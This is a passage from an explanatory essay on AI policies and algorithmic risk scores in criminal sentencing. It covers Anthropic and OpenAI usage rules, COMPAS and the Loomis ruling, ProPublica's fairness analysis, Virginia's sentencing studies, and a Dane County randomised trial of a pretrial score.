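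A lack of authority might be another reason. OpenAI says it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body", but it says this about supervising governments and does not argue that a model lacks the authority to punish.

### What the companies can see

Anthropic has a team that monitors how people use its models. It can warn users, slow or limit their access, or cut them off. Automatic safeguards may also block an answer, although Anthropic says a block doesn't in itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI also monitors use, can withdraw access, and lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

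The companies mainly see what people type and what the model answers, so a ban on suggestions is easier to check than a requirement for human review. If Claude has suggested "thirty months", the conversation shows it, but OpenAI can't tell from a conversation whether anybody thought about the answer afterwards. Anthropic still has to work out who is asking. A judge or a law student could ask how long a 19-year-old burglar should spend in prison. The ban probably doesn't apply to the student, because she isn't taking part in a criminal justice process, but her question may look exactly like the judge's.

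Products sold to courts are easier to find than individual judges who use Claude. A company that builds on Claude has to follow Anthropic's policy, and Marks & Clerk warn that it may also be held responsible for what its users do. They doubt whether Anthropic's safety teams can stop misuse in practice, and ask whether contracts are enough or governments need to regulate and enforce the limits.

A developer has far less control if it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without going through the developer. The licence may forbid use in sentencing, but the developer has no account to close and might never learn that a court had broken the terms. If it did, its main remedy would be to sue. A court could therefore get a suggested sentence from a downloaded model, regardless of Anthropic's policy.

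### Exceptions for governments

Both companies make exceptions for governments, which run courts and prisons. Anthropic has said since 2024 that it may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the agreed limits and safeguards adequate. The wording does not rule out adapting the criminal justice ban, so Anthropic could agree to let a prison service use Claude to recommend parole.

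OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners, and says it supports law enforcement uses that keep human judgment and accountability. Its agreement with the US Department of War includes such limits. The department may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI rules out some uses, including high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

Anthropic doesn't always grant government customers the exceptions they want. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), a September article in the news outlet Semafor, reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Two anonymous senior officials said they worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons and using vague terms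 that it could interpret broadly. One said the company was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Anthropic declined to comment.

That dispute was about surveillance, and so was part of a more serious one in 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk that February, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither dispute involved a court seeking help with a sentence, but the officials' complaint would apply in court too.

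The complaint is that a private company should not decide how a court does its work. Suppose a legislature, after public hearings and a vote, passed a law that let judges consult a sentence recommender. Anthropic could still refuse to let Claude do the job, although voters did not elect it and can't remove it. It could also reverse that decision at the next update. Albergotti contrasts this with Microsoft Excel, which a government agency can buy and use to count weapons or pencils. OpenAI accepts part of the argument. It says in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI, but it then lists the uses it will not support.

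The reply is that a company can refuse to sell something without governing the buyer. Some drug manufacturers refuse to sell their products for executions, and they don't claim any power over who is sentenced to death. If Anthropic doesn't let Claude suggest sentences, a judge keeps all her powers and can sentence a burglar as she did before Claude existed. The legislature can pay someone else to build the tool. A developer also knows things about its model's errors that a court may not, and it would be strange to make the company support a use it considers unsafe.

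This reply is convincing as long as the court can use another supplier, but it is weaker when there are few. Albergotti reported that in some cases Claude models were the only leading ones cleared for top secret work, so Anthropic's refusal had much the same effect on those contractors as a legal ban. Sentencing rarely involves secret material, so a court has more choice. The reply also works only for refusals. If Anthropic agreed to let a prison service use Claude for parole recommendations, it would be helping to decide how the state punishes people, under safeguards it had negotiated with the prison service without the prisoners' involvement.

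## COMPAS and the Loomis ruling on risk scores at sentencing

American judges were consulting risk scores long before Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rules about sentencing. The best-known scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe, now equivant, developed in the late 1990s. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) decided whether a judge may consider a COMPAS score when choosing a sentence. A few weeks earlier, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, had reported that the software's mistakes disadvantaged black defendants more than white ones.

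### What COMPAS measures

COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, according to ProPublica, some given by the defendant and the rest taken from criminal records. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a manual for probation and prison staff, describes two kinds of scale built from these answers. Needs scales cover problems that staff might address, such as drug use, unstable housing or friends who commit crimes. Risk scales predict misconduct before trial, any new offence, or a new violent offence.

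The manual gives the formula for the violence scale, without the numbers:

violence risk = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with work and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight, which Northpointe set according to how strongly that item correlated with new violent offences in its data. The software then ranks the total against those of a "norm group" of other offenders and reports a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A man who scores 4 has a higher total than about 30% of the norm group and a lower total than about 60%. The score is a relative ranking, not a probability, so a fairly dangerous man could score 3 if the norm group were unusually violent.

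One of the manual's examples shows how much a risk score can differ from a judgment of blame. An imaginary man of 51 has five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, which put him in the top tenth for history of violence. He still scores only 3 for violence risk, mainly because he is middle-aged and his first arrest was at 33. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would score 8. The violence scale also ignores the current offence, which is where a sentencing judge starts, because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict later violence in general.

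### How a planning tool reached the courtroom

Northpointe built COMPAS to help with the placement, supervision and "case management" of offenders. A high score for criminal friends, for example, should lead a probation officer to help the person plan how to avoid them. Probation and parole departments were the first to use such tools, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012. Presentence reports could then include the COMPAS bar charts.

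Judges and lawyers had also been asking for this sort of information. Without it, judges often relied on hunches about who would reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites a 2007 resolution in which the chief justices of the American states backed sentencing practices that research had shown to reduce reoffending. The American Bar Association worried that prison made low-risk offenders worse by mixing them with high-risk ones, and it urged states to adopt risk tools. Several legislatures, including Kentucky's, later required judges to consider them.

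Wisconsin's presentence reports carried a warning against using COMPAS scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. *2015-16 Term*, a digest of Wisconsin appeals, notes that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Michigan used it in a way closer to its original purpose. According to the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), a guide for Michigan's judges and lawyers, two judges had received almost 350 presentence reports with COMPAS information by August 2016. They said the information had not changed their sentences but had helped them match probation conditions to each person's needs.

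### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

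COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three risk scales, and the prosecutor told the court that these ratings should affect the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk tools. He also believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six years to be spent in prison and five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

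Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge could not tell from the charts how COMPAS had compared the defendant with other people, or even which state those people came from. Thompson thought that judges who relied on the charts ran a serious risk of overestimating how dangerous a defendant was. Judge Horne refused and said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

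### The secret method

On appeal, Loomis argued that Horne's use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Wisconsin defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to check the presentence report for mistakes. Loomis said he could not check his score because Northpointe treats the software's weights as a trade secret. He could see that he had scored high, but not how the software had calculated the score.

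The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, including his twelve previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

That reply covers errors in the data but not in the formula. If someone had typed twelve arrests instead of two, Loomis could have pointed out the mistake, but he could not have shown how much correcting it should lower his score. He also could not have shown that the formula gave arrests too much weight, if it did.

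Defenders of the ruling can point out that nobody knows exactly how much weight a judge gives each factor either. Horne never said how many months the shooting had added to the sentence. Outsiders can also test a secret formula by comparing its scores with what people went on to do. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, did this for probationers and found that 16.9% of those rated low risk, 32.7% of those rated medium and 53.8% of those rated high were later rearrested. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited that study but admitted that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin.

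A test like New York's can show that a tool works fairly well for a population, but not whether it made a mistake about Loomis, which is what he needed to know. Keeping the formula secret may also have added little accuracy. In her concurrence, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. A court could print a formula that simple in the presentence report.

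### Other people's records

Loomis also argued that COMPAS had led the court to sentence him as a member of a group. The COMPAS manual gives this argument some support, since it says risk assessment is "not about prediction at the individual level". It compares COMPAS to car insurance, where a young man with poor credit may pay more even if he has never had an accident. Similarly, a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision can get a high score for risk of violence even if he has never been arrested for a violent offense.

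The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a sentence determined by a COMPAS score might not be individualised enough. But it held that a score considered along with other evidence helps a judge individualise a sentence, because she knows more about the defendant.

Any forecast about a person draws on what other people have done. If Horne had ignored COMPAS and reasoned only that a man with twelve arrests would probably be arrested again, he would also have been generalising, from a smaller and less reliable memory of past cases. So the use of group data isn't enough to rule out a score. Loomis's objection is stronger against factors outside an offender's control, such as age or childhood schooling, because adding prison time for these factors would punish him for how often similar people reoffend.

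### Gender

Loomis's last due process argument was that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought it might count being male as a risk factor. The state said that everyone took the same test and that COMPAS then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Northpointe's manual describes separate rankings for men and women as the default, which fits the state's account.

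The state defended this as more accurate, arguing that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored the difference would be wrong about both. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed and added that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on his sex. But ranking men and women separately doesn't guarantee that a label means the same for both. In the Florida data that ProPublica examined, 61% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women.

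Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The court found that Oklahoma's statistics about young men and drinking did not justify the law. But that case concerned equal protection, a separate constitutional right that Loomis had not invoked. The Wisconsin ruling therefore leaves open whether a man could win with an equal protection claim.

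### What the court allowed

All seven justices upheld the sentence. Under the ruling, a Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to attach. The judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

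The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits, along with five warnings:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
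- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The Indiana Supreme Court had set a similar limit in 2010, allowing risk scores to influence how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by COMPAS's developer, equivant, presented the Wisconsin decision more favorably. It said the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, although it also quoted the condition that the limits be observed.

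The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. The court says that a judge may use the score as one factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community, but may not use it to decide whether to send him to prison. For a man in Loomis's position, those are very nearly the same decision. The court didn't say that scores may be used only to keep people out of prison, though one could read the ruling that way, and that reading would suit the bar association's original aim. It upheld Loomis's sentence even though the judge had given his high score as one reason for refusing probation.

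### Whether a judge can follow the rule

The rule is easy to apply when the other factors already support the same sentence. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS, and the court concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight.

The rule is harder to follow in close cases. Suppose a judge can't decide whether to give the 19-year-old burglar probation. He has a job offer and seems sorry, but he missed several appointments while on bail. Then she sees a COMPAS score of 9 and sends him to prison. She can truthfully say that she considered several factors, and cite the missed appointments as an independent reason. But if he would have got probation without the score, the score determined the sentence. To be sure of obeying the rule, she would have to choose between prison and probation before seeing the score, and use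 it only to set the conditions of any supervision.

An appeal court would struggle to notice the problem, because the court relies on the judge's own account of what influenced the sentence. Even sincere accounts can be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. They also list experiments in which judges' decisions moved towards a number they had just seen. Horne may well have been right that he would have passed the same sentence without the risk score, but no one, including him, could check.

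The strongest argument for the rule is that judges don't seem to defer to scores very much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of over-reliance in the research so far, and the experience of Virginia's judges shows in more detail how scores affect real sentences. A judge without a score will still guess at the risk, perhaps from the defendant's manner in court. The duty to give independent reasons also rules out the worst case, in which a judge gives a bar chart as the only reason for a sentence.

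The written warnings help less, because a judge can learn from them to be careful but not how much to discount a score. If she reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders, she still can't know whether to treat a black defendant's 8 as a 7, and adjusting his score because of his race would raise a constitutional problem of its own. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, but a trial judge is unlikely to learn more about COMPAS than the justices did. By her account, they repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, after the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

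### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

The warning about minority offenders drew on ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which compared, for example, a black woman whom COMPAS had rated high risk but who was not charged with any new crime and a white man rated low risk who later stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Any tool that makes mistakes will produce pairs like that, so the statistics matter more.

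ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' risk scores with their later criminal records. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores from before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release on bail. They counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender, and treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

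For the 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years, ProPublica found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica focused on the first two rows, which show that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, and that white reoffenders were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe focused on the last row in its reply, arguing that a fair score should mean the same thing for every defendant. By that test, COMPAS was about equally reliable for both groups, or slightly harsher on white defendants.

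ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score after it adjusted for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. The adjustment left out other facts that COMPAS uses, such as education and employment, so the gap is weaker evidence of bias in the formula than it sounds. But if those facts explain the gap, black defendants get higher scores partly because they have had worse schools and fewer jobs, and that does not make the scores a better guide to punishment.

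A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset that inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the error rates in the first two rows, but it has a larger effect on the share of people flagged by COMPAS who were arrested again within two years. ProPublica put that share at 61% overall, and it falls to about 52% when recalculated with the corrected reoffending rate and the same error rates.

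### Why both sides' figures can be right

A risk score can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag far more people in one of them. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in Group A who will not reoffend, compared with 120 of the 700 in Group B.

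| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Will not reoffend but flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool has to flag more of its members to find 60% of them. Since 40% of the flags are wrong in both groups, more flags mean more wrong flags. Group A also has fewer people who won't reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

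The general relationship is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. In Group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%. If v and c are the same for two groups but p is higher in one, that group must have the higher false positive rate. The only ways out are equal reoffending rates or a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova, an American statistician, derived this relationship in 2016 in response to the COMPAS dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result that year for risk scores that are not just yes-or-no labels.

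In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS also flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders, which further widened the gap in false positives.

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what fairness requires, and a better formula would not have settled the disagreement as long as the groups' reoffending rates differed and the tool still made mistakes. Northpointe's standard suits a judge who wants a score of 8 to mean the same for every defendant. ProPublica's standard suits a defendant who won't reoffend and wants to know how likely the court is to treat him as if he will. A court could equalize the false positive rates by requiring a higher score to flag black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race.

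The harm a false positive does depends on what happens to the person flagged. Wrongly placing someone on a drug treatment programme wastes some money and some of their time. Wrongly adding a year to their prison sentence is much worse, and in Broward that mistake would have fallen on black defendants about twice as often. This is a good reason to take seriously COMPAS's original restriction to supervision and treatment.

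Both standards also count arrests as crimes. If the police arrest black offenders more readily than white offenders who do the same things, some of the difference in recorded reoffending rates comes from policing. A score could satisfy Northpointe's test perfectly and still overstate how often black defendants commit crimes.

### Later research and present use

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people with no legal training to read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would reoffend. They did about as well as COMPAS, and many people took this as proof that the software was worthless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants probably did this well because they were told after each answer whether they had been right, so they could learn as they went. In later studies without that feedback, people did considerably worse. The 2018 participants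 also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a real judge has to pick them out of police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's behaviour in court.

Later reviews have not changed estimates of COMPAS's accuracy much. A 2021 review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe covered six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three of the eleven studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. But this research mostly applied Northpointe's standard of fairness, so it would tend to miss the kind of gap ProPublica reported.

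The legal position has also changed little. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Its limits bind only Wisconsin's judges, and courts elsewhere follow their own state's law.

COMPAS is still on sale. equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* introduces a revised version, the COMPAS-R Core, and says practitioners have used the original for 25 years to make decisions about supervision and treatment. equivant's product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, also offers COMPAS for supervising people and planning their rehabilitation, which is close to what Northpointe first built it for.

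## How Virginia's judges used risk scores

Researchers can check whether sentences changed across thousands of cases once judges had risk scores, even though nobody can check whether Eric Loomis would have got the same sentence without COMPAS. Virginia is a good place to study this because its sentencing commission has kept records of every felony (serious crime) sentence since 1995, and the state introduced its score on a known date.

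### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk assessment in sentencing, the state adopted risk scores to avert a fiscal "collapse" of its prison system. The legislature wanted to make room by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The sentencing commission designed a points system to identify them, tried it in six court circuits, and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

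According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. It then gave points for the type of offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. The score covered people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny (theft) offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

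A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points. If the total fell below a cut-off, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the guideline sentence. The alternative to prison, which in Virginia means more than twelve months, was probation or a shorter term in jail. The alternative to jail was probation or another penalty outside custody.

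Judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but they could ignore the box recommending an alternative sentence without doing so, because both the usual sentence and the alternative counted as within the guidelines. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* now requires the judicial officer to make the sentencing decision. In practice, prosecutors also influenced sentences, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas and the score was available during plea negotiations.

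### The effect on sentences and reoffending

To test whether the recommendation affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups are much alike, except that only those below the cut-off get the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and those just above got sentences about 23% longer. In the online appendix to a later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimated the gap in sentence length at about 1.75 months, using data on 9,404 people with scores.

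Still, judges diverted only 44% of the people recommended for it. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's judges, found a similar figure of 42% and said the rate varied extremely widely between judges. Most of the judges surveyed agreed that the risk of reoffending should count, but most also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, which makes a recommendation to divert someone harder to follow. One judge had no faith in the scores and told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics". The diversion rate later fell to between 35% and 40%.

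The comparison around the cut-off can't show whether the policy reduced imprisonment overall. For that, Stevenson and Doleac looked at how sentences changed after July 2002 for people eligible for a score, and subtracted the change for people who weren't eligible. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally. The 2023 appendix covers 64,675 cases from two years before the change and two years after it:

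| | Estimated change for eligible defendants |
|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 1.0 percentage point |
| Sentence length | up about 4% |
| New felony conviction within three years | up 0.8 percentage points |

All three estimates run counter to the policy's aim of saving prison places, but they are small and could easily be due to chance. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

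The commission intended the risk score only to make sentences milder. But after it was introduced, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges probably treated an unchecked box as advice, just as they did a checked one.

That exchange should have reduced crime if the score gave judges new information. The score had some predictive power. Among defendants who stayed out of custody, those in the riskiest tenth were about 14 percentage points more likely to reoffend than those in the safest tenth. But its AUC was only 0.579, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with a more advanced method and much more data, including race, and reached only 0.591. Predicting which minor offenders will commit another felony is hard with any formula that uses their age, job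 and criminal record.

Virginia also introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged. Yet after the state introduced the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. A judge may lose her job if a man she releases attacks someone, but few people will notice if she keeps a harmless man in prison too long.

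Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and court officials in Pennsylvania and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing score, largely for organisational reasons rather than distrust of technology. Nobody could have predicted these results from the formulas alone, because the scores' effect depended on what judges wanted, what they feared and whether they read the form.

### A second study with a different answer

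A later study of Virginia seems much more favourable. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist, led the analysis of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. According to Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the recommendations increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding custody by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation were nearly a month shorter on average.

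Much of the disagreement between Ho and Stevenson and Doleac comes from which defendants they compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges used to imprison 80 out of 100 low-risk defendants and 80 out of 100 high-risk ones, and that with the score they imprison 74 and 86. A researcher who looks only at the low-risk group will report that the score kept people out of prison, while one who looks at everyone will report no difference, since 160 people go to prison either way. Ho's main figures are about low-risk offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac also found that those offenders did better.

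The two studies differ more seriously about reoffending. Ho found that when the score recommended an alternative to custody, about 14% of people reoffended if the judge agreed and 25.71% if the judge chose custody. He concluded that following the recommendations reduces both imprisonment and reoffending.

But judges chose which low-risk people to lock up. If a man with a low score has just lost his home and turns up to court drunk, the judge may send him to jail, and he may well reoffend later. The gap between the two groups could then exist because judges noticed something the score missed, rather than because jail made people more likely to reoffend. Unless Ho's analysis fully accounted for the judges' reasons, we can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

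The cut-off gives a better test, because the judge doesn't decide which side of it someone falls on. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above it, who spent more time in custody, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. After seven years the gap was still 6 points. Part of the gap exists because people in prison can't commit crimes such as shoplifting. The result was not statistically significant when the researchers counted convictions instead of charges. Even so, the finding is evidence against the claim that diverting these offenders doesn't increase crime.

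The studies' findings on race are more similar than they first seem. According to Tulane University's release, judges were more likely to refuse probation to Black defendants when the score recommended it. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. In Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, Black defendants' sentences were 12% to 15% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence.

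The score also favoured white defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk label than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. It used prior imprisonment, employment and marital status, but not race. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the racial gap in sentences grew across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in the gap in sentence length. The lack of a clear statewide change is probably because judges had already been harsher on Black defendants without a score. In the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the score had widened the racial gap, whereas Ho measured the gap that existed while judges used the score.

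### The 19-year-old and the 45-year-old

Virginia's score gave 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for five or more previous spells in jail or prison as an adult. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but giving it this much weight conflicts with an old tradition of leniency towards the young.

Suppose two men, aged 19 and 45, are convicted of stealing power tools of the same value from the same shop. Both are single and out of work, and their criminal records are identical. The older man's risk score is five points below the cut-off, so the officer ticks the box and the man has a fair chance of probation. The 19-year-old gets 13 more points for his age, which puts him eight points above the cut-off, so the officer leaves the box empty.

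Most people would blame the 45-year-old more than the 19-year-old. At 19, people tend to be more impulsive and more easily influenced by friends, and many grow out of crime without going to prison. A man of 45 has had decades to learn better. A judge who only wants to prevent the next theft would give the 19-year-old the heavier sentence, but one who punishes according to culpability would give him the lighter one, even if she believes the forecast.

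A risk label can hide this conflict. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) discusses an argument by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin about how risk scores treat youth. A judge told only that a young woman is "high risk" may take this as a fact about her character, when much of the score may come from her age. If the judge had considered her age directly, it might have been a reason for leniency. Virginia's judges could look up the points in the worksheets, but the cover sheet showed only the box.

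Many judges were lenient with young defendants anyway. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants under 23 with older ones who had the same score and guideline sentence, and found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert the younger group. The difference appeared on both sides of the cut-off, and it was large above it, where judges diverted only 16% of people on average.

Young defendants still fared worse after Virginia introduced the score. Their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12%. The researchers estimated through simulation that the relative increase in the chance of jail or prison would have been about 15 points if judges had followed the score strictly. Judges prevented most of that increase by departing from the recommendations.

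Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were more likely showing mercy than predicting crime badly. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people than towards others with the same scores, and their departures didn't follow the researchers' own estimates of risk. This doesn't prove what the judges were thinking, since they may have seen signs of risk that nobody recorded. But if Stevenson and Doleac are right, a study that counts every lenient sentence for a risky teenager as a mistake has the omitted payoff problem and will exaggerate how much a score could improve sentencing.

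The American criminologist Norval Morris offered a compromise called limiting retributivism, which *Assessing Risk* says most approaches to risk scores in sentencing have adopted. What an offender deserves sets the maximum penalty, and the judge may consider risk below that maximum. If either thief deserves at most a year in prison, she can't give the 19-year-old two years on the grounds that he might steal again, but she can give him the full year and the 45-year-old probation. Neither man gets more than he deserves, but the less culpable one gets the harsher sentence. Someone who thinks punishments should reflect differences in blame will find that hard to accept.

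### A randomised trial in Dane County

Virginia introduced its score everywhere outside the pilot circuits on the same day, so researchers had to compare different periods and groups. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor pretrial score, so the results concern detention before trial, not punishment.

The judge in these hearings chose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to be released, and a "signature bond", which requires no payment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge got the PSA. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and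 family. The trial assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the 2020 analysis covered only one judge.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of those interim data, with 1,891 cases:

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
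|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to about 75%. When the two disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. The share of people who had to pay cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. As in Virginia, the advice seems to have changed which people got stricter treatment more than it changed how many did.

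It is harder to find out whether the new choices were better. If the judge demands bail from a woman who would have behaved perfectly well without it, nobody ever sees the mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round this by comparing the two halves of the experiment. Let r be the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and then misbehaved, s the share who got one and behaved, and k the share who would behave if everyone got one. The judge makes a mistake with everyone in r. She also makes one with each well-behaved person from whom she demands cash, and that share is k − s. So

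total error rate = r + k − s

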